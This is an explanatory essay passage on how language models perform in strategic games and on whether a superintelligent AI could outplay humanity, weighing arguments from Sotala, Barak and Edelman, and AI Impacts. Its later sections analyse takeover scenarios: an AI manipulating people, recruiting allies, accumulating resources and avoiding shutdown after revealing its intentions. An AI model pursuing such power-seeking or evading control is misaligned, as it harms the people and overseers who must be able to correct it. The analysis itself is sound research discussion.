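A more direct test is to count how often a model wins. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had 20 models play the two-thirds game against guesses that people had already made on MobLab, an online platform for economics games. The people therefore couldn't react to the models.

The table shows nine of the models. The third column gives each model's average error across several games, on a scale of 0 to 100, in a separate test where it predicted a person's next move from their earlier ones. The last column shows the share of correct answers to multiple-choice questions from the International Economics Olympiad, a student contest.

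| Model | Guessing games won | Error in predicting a person's next move | Economics questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 18.7 | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 17% | 18.1 | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16% | 17.7 | 95% |
| GLM-5.2 | 16% | 18.8 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15% | 19.3 | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 19.4 | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% | 22.0 | 95% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8% | 21.1 | 96% |
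| Centaur | 4% | 23.3 | 38% |

Whether 17% is a good result depends on group size, since an average player wins about 17% of the time in a group of six but only 5% in a group of 20. The differences between models are easier to interpret. With 1,000 test cases, a gap of one or two points could easily be luck, but the gap between 17% and 10% is much too large to be luck.

Predicting people seems to matter more here than skill at economics. Of the 20 models, the five with the highest win rates were also the five that best predicted people's next moves. GPT-5.4 answered 96% of the economics questions correctly but won only 8% of its guessing games. GPT-4.1, an older model that doesn't reason at length before answering, got 78% of the questions right and won more than twice as many games.

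We can't tell from win rates alone whether the newer GPT models reasoned too far towards zero, because a model can also lose by guessing too high. That explanation would fit the results of the Danish newspaper readers who could solve the two-player game, many of whom had guessed too low against the crowd. Claude Opus 5 did well at both the economics questions and the guessing game, so doing well at one doesn't require doing badly at the other.

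### Can a model work out how its opponent thinks?

*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) tested whether four language models could identify an opponent's level of reasoning from a record of its earlier moves and go one level higher.

This requires a game in which every level makes a different move. Matching pennies, for example, would not work because higher levels soon repeat the moves of lower ones. The researchers also wanted to avoid well-known games, since a model could reproduce the published answer without working it out. So they designed one new game and changed the payoffs of three existing ones.

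In one of the altered games, two players each name a whole number from 50 to 70 and receive that many points. A player who names exactly two less than the other gets 24 extra points, and a player who names exactly one less gets 8. A level-0 player ignores the opponent and names 70. A level-1 player names 68, which earns 68 + 24 = 92 points against a level-0 player. A level-2 player names 66, and the number drops by two with each further level, reaching 50 at level 10.

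The new game puts five players in a ring, and each player's bonus depends on their neighbours' numbers. The other two games are an auction in which even the losers pay their bids and a bargaining game in which two players each demand a share of 20 points.

Zhang and Sarkar ran each game in two ways. In one, they told the model how deeply its opponent reasoned. In the other, they gave it no description but let it look up 30 of the opponent's past moves, which a computer had generated from a chosen level of reasoning with some random variation. The table shows how often the four models chose exactly the right number, using the past moves with the least variation.

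| Game | Told the opponent's level | Shown 30 past moves |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers from 50 to 70 | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Five players in a ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| Auction | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Bargaining | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |

The models were mostly good at reasoning to the level they were told to reach. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score in every game in the middle column, but its individual steps were correct and it usually stopped just one level short.

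Working out the level from past moves was much harder in three of the four games. The models were usually within one level of the right answer in the auction, but almost never in the bargaining game. Their accuracy also fell when the past moves were more random, which is a problem for predicting people, whose choices are often erratic.

When the past moves came from a level-0 opponent, the models correctly described what the opponent would do but didn't choose the best reply. They kept reasoning for several more steps and chose a number suited to an opponent who reasons much more deeply.

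In *CHBench*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) also gave language models a record of earlier play. Six older models played each other for 30 rounds in each of 15 games, most of them randomly generated tables of payoffs. The researchers estimated which mixture of reasoning levels best described each model's choices. Without a record of earlier rounds, the models' average levels ranged from 0.66 to 1.13. With a full record, the average rose for every model, to between 1.03 and 1.54.

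A higher level isn't necessarily better, because the best level depends on the opponent's. Showing that memory made the models better at responding to their opponents would require comparing each model's choices with the best replies to what its opponents did. Both this study and Zhang and Sarkar's used artificial opponents, so neither shows how well language models can predict human players.

### Models that imitate human choices

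Researchers sometimes use language models instead of human volunteers because the models are cheaper and faster. This works only if a group of simulated players varies as much as a group of real ones.

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working draft, Teo (2026) tested this with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a freely available model family. Unlike people's guesses in the two-thirds game, each model's clustered at only one or two numbers. The largest model guessed 44.44 almost every time, even when Teo raised the setting that makes answers more random. That is the highest guess left after two rounds of elimination, and it would have missed the target in Nagel's experiment by 20 points.

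The simulated players also failed to change their behaviour over several rounds as people do. Teo had them play a public goods game in groups of four, in which each player receives 20 tokens per round and decides how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, so the group gains from contributions but an individual earns more by keeping the tokens. In an earlier experiment, people's contributions fell by about 0.9 tokens per round, but the simulated players' average contributions rose slightly at every model size.

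Teo thinks the models recall a fixed level of reasoning they associate with a type of game, and don't update it as they play. The results fit this explanation but can't prove it, because they show only what the models chose. They also may not hold for newer systems. Teo notes that larger models in another study did stop cooperating in the last round of a game, as a player thinking ahead would.

Training on human decisions can make simulated players more varied. Researchers made Centaur by further training a language model on a large collection of psychology experiments. Huang and colleagues compared models with people on nine tasks involving games, surveys and personality scores. On average, Centaur's answers were 93% as spread out as people's, compared with 53% to 70% for six leading general-purpose models.

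The spread of guesses matters even for predicting an average. A model that leaves out unusual answers will tend to miss effects like the one in the Danish contest, where some very high guesses raised the target.

However, a model's answers can vary as much as people's and still fall on different numbers. To check for this, Huang and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far, on average, the model's answers would have to move to match people's. Suppose three people choose 10, 20 and 30, and a model answers 20 each time. The model has the right average, but two of its answers would have to move by 10, so the distance is 20 ÷ 3, or about 6.7.

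Two samples of people's first choices in several economics games would typically differ by a distance of 2.0 through chance alone, and no model can be expected to do better than that. The distance between Centaur's predictions and people's choices was 16.9, about eight times as large. Claude Opus 5 did worse, at 26.7, but DeepSeek V3.2, a general-purpose model, matched Centaur at 16.9. These models therefore still miss much of the pattern in people's choices, even when predicting a whole population.

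Individuals are harder still to predict in a game when the model has no data on how they play it. When given data on a person's behavior in other games, the best of the 20 models missed that person's first choice in a new game by an average of 24.8 points out of 100, and Centaur missed by 29.3. Always predicting 50 would miss by 25 on average if people's choices were spread evenly from 0 to 100.

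Centaur's 4% win rate in the guessing game also shows that imitating people is different from beating them. In the test, Centaur had to give a winning number directly. It might do much better as part of a program that instead averaged many of its imitated guesses and multiplied the result by two-thirds.

More training data seems to help most with predicting crowds. Huang and colleagues trained two general-purpose models on about 650,000 examples, mostly people's choices in games and answers to surveys. The models' predictions improved by 46% to 63% for whole populations, but by only 4% to 12% for individuals. Better population predictions are more useful in a large guessing game, where only the average matters. Most of the games in the test also appeared in the training data, with different players, so these gains may not carry over to unfamiliar games.

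### How people play against language models

All of these models learned from, or played against, people who were facing other people. People who know they are facing an AI may play differently. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) tested this in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* by having 72 university students play the two-thirds game against other people and against LLMs.

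Each group had three players, and the winner received £3. The students first played against two other students and later in the session against ChatGPT and Claude, without seeing any earlier results. Their average guess fell from 29 against people to 23 against the language models. Half of the students lowered their guess against the models, by 18 points on average, while 38% raised it, by 7 points on average.

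Much of the change came from students who chose zero. Three did so against people and 11 against the language models. Without the zeros, the averages were 30.5 against people and 27.2 against the models. Six of the 11 said the models could reason their way to zero. Four expected the models to cooperate by choosing zero so that everyone could share the prize, and one expected them to cooperate at least with each other.

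Every student played against people first, so practice alone might explain their lower guesses the second time. In three of the four sessions, the students had already played several other guessing games before the human version, so they had less left to learn. In those sessions, the average guess fell by only 4.1 points, which could be due to chance. The share of zeros still rose from 5.6% to 16.7%, though this too was somewhat uncertain (p = 0.066).

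Barak and Costa-Gomes also report that the strongest reasoners were the most likely to choose zero against the models. This would make sense, because a player has to understand the equilibrium before expecting an opponent to choose it. But they count 12 people in this group in one place and 17 in another, so the size of the difference is unclear.

The students greatly overestimated their opponents. The researchers had asked the versions of ChatGPT and Claude available in early 2024 for their guesses, and both chose 50. The mistake did not hurt the students, because in a group of three, any number below 50 beats two guesses of 50. If a student chose zero, the average was 33.3 and the target 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. In a large group of players guessing 50, the target would have been about 33, and zero would have lost.

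People's beliefs about an AI affect what it should do, even if those beliefs are wrong. Suppose a program has learned from games between people and expects an average guess of 29. In a large group, it would guess 19.3. If the other players knew about the program and lowered their average to 23, as these students did, the target would be 15.3. The program would miss by 4 points, even if its data accurately described how people play among themselves.

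The same problem could affect programs that play other games. Diplodocus and Cicero, the Diplomacy programs that learned from human games, played anonymously, so their opponents couldn't adjust to a player they knew was a machine. Their results don't show how well they would have done if opponents had known which player was the machine.

A program could instead learn from games in which people knew they were facing an AI, but those records might soon go out of date. The students in 2024 were responding to what they had heard about chatbots or to their own experience with them. People who have watched a model guess 50 will probably guess higher next time, and people who have lost to a better model may guess lower.

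## Do these results show that a far more capable AI could outplay humanity?

The games don't settle this question, but they weaken some arguments on each side. Poker programs have beaten people heavily without predicting them, so an AI that is limited in how well it can predict people might still beat them. But Libratus and Pluribus could train by self-play only because a computer can simulate the rules of poker exactly, so their success doesn't show that the same method would work in politics or war.

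Some researchers fear that a superintelligent AI, one far more intelligent than any person, could have goals that conflict with ours and could outmanoeuvre everybody who tried to stop it. Others think the world is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to give it such a large advantage. The main writers on both sides base their arguments mostly on chaos, human expertise and the difficulty of long-term planning, not on poker or guessing games.

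### The case for a small advantage

More intelligence gives little help with some predictions, according to Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, because some systems are chaotic. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially, so

how far ahead one can predict = ln(largest acceptable error ÷ initial error) ÷ growth rate.

If an error grows tenfold every day, measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more precisely extends a forecast by only three days. More than about 10 days ahead, detailed weather simulations do worse than looking up the usual weather for that place.

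Single nerve cells and small networks of them can also behave chaotically. Heninger and Johnson think this probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable even to a superintelligence, which would make people harder to manipulate. But they acknowledge that nobody knows how much the chaos in these cells affects what a person does.

A companion page, AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), compares three games. Almost everybody can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so extra intelligence doesn't help. In chess, there is plenty of room to play better than humans do. In pinball, nobody can plan beyond a few bounces, so a superintelligence could do better than people only by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table. The page suggests that there may also be a fairly low limit on how persuasive anything can be.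 It proposes checking this against the most effective brainwashing people have managed, but its author had not yet done so.

*AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman, focuses more on long-term planning. They expect AI to become extremely good at jobs like engineering, where someone can judge each piece of work on its own merits. They expect it to have a much smaller advantage in running a company or a country, because over several years chance and many other people's reactions will upset any elaborate plan. They also think it is a mistake to imagine AI competing against unaided humans, because the people defending themselves would have their own AI engineers and advisers.

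A sceptic could also cite evidence from games, though these authors don't. Brown and Sandholm chose not to try to out-predict the professionals, and exploitative play gained little against the strongest poker programs. In the guessing game, a player who reasons far beyond the crowd loses. People also adapt as they gain experience and when they know they are playing against an AI.

### The case for a large advantage

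In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala agrees that no AI could make a single plan that covers every possibility, but he doesn't think it would need to. In most games, an expert can't work out a winning strategy from the first move either, but beats a novice by responding better as the game develops. He thinks an AI could have a similar advantage over people by learning from new situations and reacting to them faster.

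Sotala describes expertise as a large stock of learned patterns and the ability to simulate what would happen next. People's mental simulations usually handle only about three causes and six steps, while computer models can include thousands of variables. More variables don't guarantee a better forecast, but he sees no reason why the limit on useful intelligence should fall at the human level. Human intelligence is probably constrained by the size of the birth canal and the energy needs of the brain, which are unrelated to how useful more intelligence would be.

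He also cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who distinguish between fields that are uncertain and fields that nobody can learn to predict. A field is learnable if the things an expert can observe are stably related to what happens next. Kahneman and Klein count poker and warfare as both uncertain and learnable, because good moves reliably improve the chances of success even though they often fail. They think long-term political events and the future prices of individual shares are almost impossible to predict.

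People make plans that work despite chaos, so chaos alone doesn't show that a superintelligence would have little advantage over us. Anyone making that argument would also have to show that we have already found most of the patterns there are to find. That is very hard to show, and if it were true, human forecasting would have little room left to improve.

A planner can also control some chaotic systems without making long-range predictions. AI Impacts gives the example of seeding clouds to change the weather, which requires adjusting the plan every day as uncertainty builds up. The pinball player does something similar by keeping the ball out of the most chaotic areas.

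The poker results are also a reply to Heninger and Johnson. Chaos in the brain may make people's choices unpredictable, but Libratus beat professional players without predicting their choices. Other games show that people's errors are often systematic enough for a simple program to exploit. In the guessing game, only so many steps of reasoning are useful, but an accurate estimate of the crowd's guesses still helps. A superintelligence could use such an estimate to pick the right number instead of reasoning all the way to zero.

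This last point describes what a capable system could do, but current systems don't do it reliably. Some language models that are excellent at economics questions do worse in guessing games than older models. The poker reply also does little to weaken Barak and Edelman's argument, because they say the real world is less predictable than chess or poker.

### How open conflict differs from a game

Fixed rules make a game easier to practice. Barak and Edelman point out that a chess program has few legal moves to consider and can return to an earlier position to try something else. A system that learns by acting in the real world can't go back in this way, and it may have to take many actions before it finds out whether any of them helped. If each action has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, about 37% of attempts get through 100 actions without reaching one, but only about 1 in 23,000 get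 through 1,000.

Barak and Edelman wrote when GPT-3 was a prominent language model. Developers have since used this kind of training successfully on longer tasks, such as programming. But a computer can often test a program and start again if it fails, which isn't possible with an election or a war.

Sotala recognises that an AI can't simulate social life as exactly as it can simulate chess or Go. Its simulated people would be only as realistic as its understanding of people, so it would need outside data to correct its mistakes. He thinks it could get plenty from videos, forums, email lists and social media, without having to interact with anyone. These records would be very useful for predicting how people treat each other, but less useful for predicting how people respond to an AI they know is trying to defeat them, since few records of that exist.

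Poker players also know exactly what each outcome is worth. In a real conflict, an AI would have to work out what governments, companies and voters want, and some of their interests would overlap with its own. The two sides might compromise, or one might threaten an outcome that is terrible for both. So the equilibrium guarantee for two-player zero-sum games wouldn't apply. In Diplomacy, for example, programs that learned from human games did about twice as well as one trained only by self-play.

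This makes the limits on predicting people matter more than they did in poker. An AI that needs allies, or needs to know which threats people will take seriously, can't rely on calculation alone. The poker matches are therefore weaker evidence that a superintelligence would win a many-sided political conflict than that it would win something closer to a two-player zero-sum game, such as a contest between an attacker and a defender in cybersecurity.

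A contest with many sides could favor either the AI or the people opposing it. Poker's rules forbid players from collaborating, but people threatened by an AI could join forces against it. But humanity has never acted as a single player, and the AI could offer some people a better deal than their human rivals do. Expert reviewers of the Diplomacy games said they would most like to cooperate with one of the programs.

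The biggest disagreement may be about the tools available to people. Barak and Edelman note that in the 1990s and 2000s, a person working with a chess program could consistently beat a program playing alone. They know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, a self-taught program that greatly improved computer chess, presumably because the human partner would now add nothing. This suggests human judgement may not help a defender much, but a person who simply followed the advice of an equally strong program would still play as well as the opponent.

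The outcome could therefore depend on whether people have AI systems nearly as capable as the one they are facing and can trust those systems. Barak and Edelman offer two reasons for optimism. Developers may be able to extract useful parts from a powerful AI without copying its long-term goals. And checking a solution is often easier than finding it, so people could use some of an AI's work without trusting it blindly. For example, they might use AI to write software and prove mathematically that it is secure.

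AI Impacts thinks people with narrower AI tools probably couldn't compete effectively with a superintelligence. It argues that people are bad at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable, and that intelligence still gives some advantage when there is chaos. On this view, Barak and Edelman have shown that the gap between a superintelligence and people with AI tools may be smaller than expected, but not that it would be close to zero. Sotala acknowledges that defenders would have sophisticated AI too, but his paper doesn't examine its effects. His argument is therefore better evidence that an AI could outperform unaided people than that it could defeat a society with sophisticated AI of its own.

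### How many decisions does a small edge need?

Pluribus had a real but small advantage on each hand, which took thousands of hands to outweigh luck. It won an average of 48 mbb (0.048 big blinds) per hand, with a standard error of 25 mbb over 10,000 hands. Multiplying the standard error by the square root of 10,000 gives a standard deviation of 2,500 mbb, or 2.5 big blinds, for a single hand.

If results are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, then

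chance of being ahead after n hands = Φ(0.048 × √n ÷ 2.5),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. The average lead grows in proportion to n, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of n.

| Hands | Average lead in big blinds | Spread due to luck | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 51% |
| 100 | 4.8 | 25 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 48 | 79 | 73% |
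| 10,000 | 480 | 250 | 97% |

These figures are too favourable to Pluribus, because Brown and Sandholm calculated the standard error after removing much of the luck, and actual winnings vary more. If the true spread were 10 big blinds per hand, for example, Pluribus would be ahead 56% of the time after 1,000 hands and 68% after 10,000. The bell curve also describes a single hand poorly, since usually only one of the six players wins the pot, and even an excellent player makes no profit on most hands.

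The size of the edge is uncertain too. If it were one standard error lower, at 23 mbb per hand, the chance of being ahead after 10,000 hands would fall from 97% to 82%, even with the smaller spread.

A superhuman poker player therefore has little advantage over a professional in a single hand. If a conflict between people and an AI came down to one event with that much luck, superior skill might hardly matter. But a real conflict could involve many decisions, and the AI's edge on each could be much larger than Pluribus's. The number of independent decisions needed for a 97% chance of being ahead is about

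(1.92 × spread ÷ edge)².

Pluribus's edge was about a fiftieth of the spread, so it needed 10,000 hands. An edge of a tenth of the spread would require about 370 decisions, a fifth would require 92, and a half would require 15.

A long campaign by an AI may also be more like a whole game of Stratego than a single poker hand. Many small advantages can accumulate during one game, and the most successful human player beat Ataraxos only once in 20 games. An AI that made slightly better decisions throughout a campaign might be just as hard to beat.

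However, this calculation assumes that the decisions succeed or fail independently. An AI with a mistaken belief about people might make the same error repeatedly. Suppose its edge is a fifth of the spread and it makes 100 decisions. If the outcomes are independent, it will finish ahead 98% of the time. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.1, the chance falls to 73%, and more decisions could not raise it above 74%.

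An AI might not get to make all of those decisions either. A poker program that loses a hand can play the next one, but an AI that fails early in an attempt to gain power might reveal its intentions, and people might shut it down. An early success could instead give it more money, computers or allies for the next stage. The games provide no estimate of how large the edges would be in such a conflict, or how much the outcomes would depend on each other.

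### Evidence from outside games

Barak and Edelman support their argument about long-term planning with data on Swedish men who took cognitive tests for the army. Doctors averaged 7.4, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7, and mayors 6.2. All three groups were above the general average, but the chief executives and mayors were far below the top 0.1%, where Barak and Edelman would expect to find them if fast information processing were the key to leadership.

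The data have other possible explanations. AI Impacts points out that leadership may require charisma as well as intelligence, and that people with one may lack the other. Intelligence could then still be very useful to a leader with enough charisma. We also can't infer much from differences among Swedish men about a system far outside the human range.

Sotala cites evidence that differences in ability matter even among very able people. A long-running American study followed people who had scored in the top 1% on tests when they were young. Of the top quarter, 3% later got a permanent post at one of the 50 leading US universities, compared with 0.4% of the bottom quarter. This is compatible with the Swedish data, because Barak and Edelman count scientific work among the short-term tasks at which they expect AI to excel.

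Forecasting tournaments are a better test of whether skill helps people see further ahead. In the Good Judgment Project, volunteers estimated the chances of political events, such as whether Greece would leave the European Union by a certain date. The best volunteers, known as superforecasters, predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away. Most people therefore forecast events up to a year away much less accurately than is possible. But Sotala also notes that accuracy falls towards chance for events three to five years away, which fits Barak and Edelman's view of long-term plans.

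The two sides also disagree about how far intelligence helps in manipulating people. Barak and Edelman doubt that it helps much, and point out that being far cleverer than a child doesn't make it easy to talk the child out of a toy. Sotala cites research in which software judged people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than their friends did. He expects a more sophisticated system to learn more from the same data. But predicting how someone will respond to an AI that is trying to influence them is much harder than judging their personality, especially if other people and their own AI systems are arguing against it.
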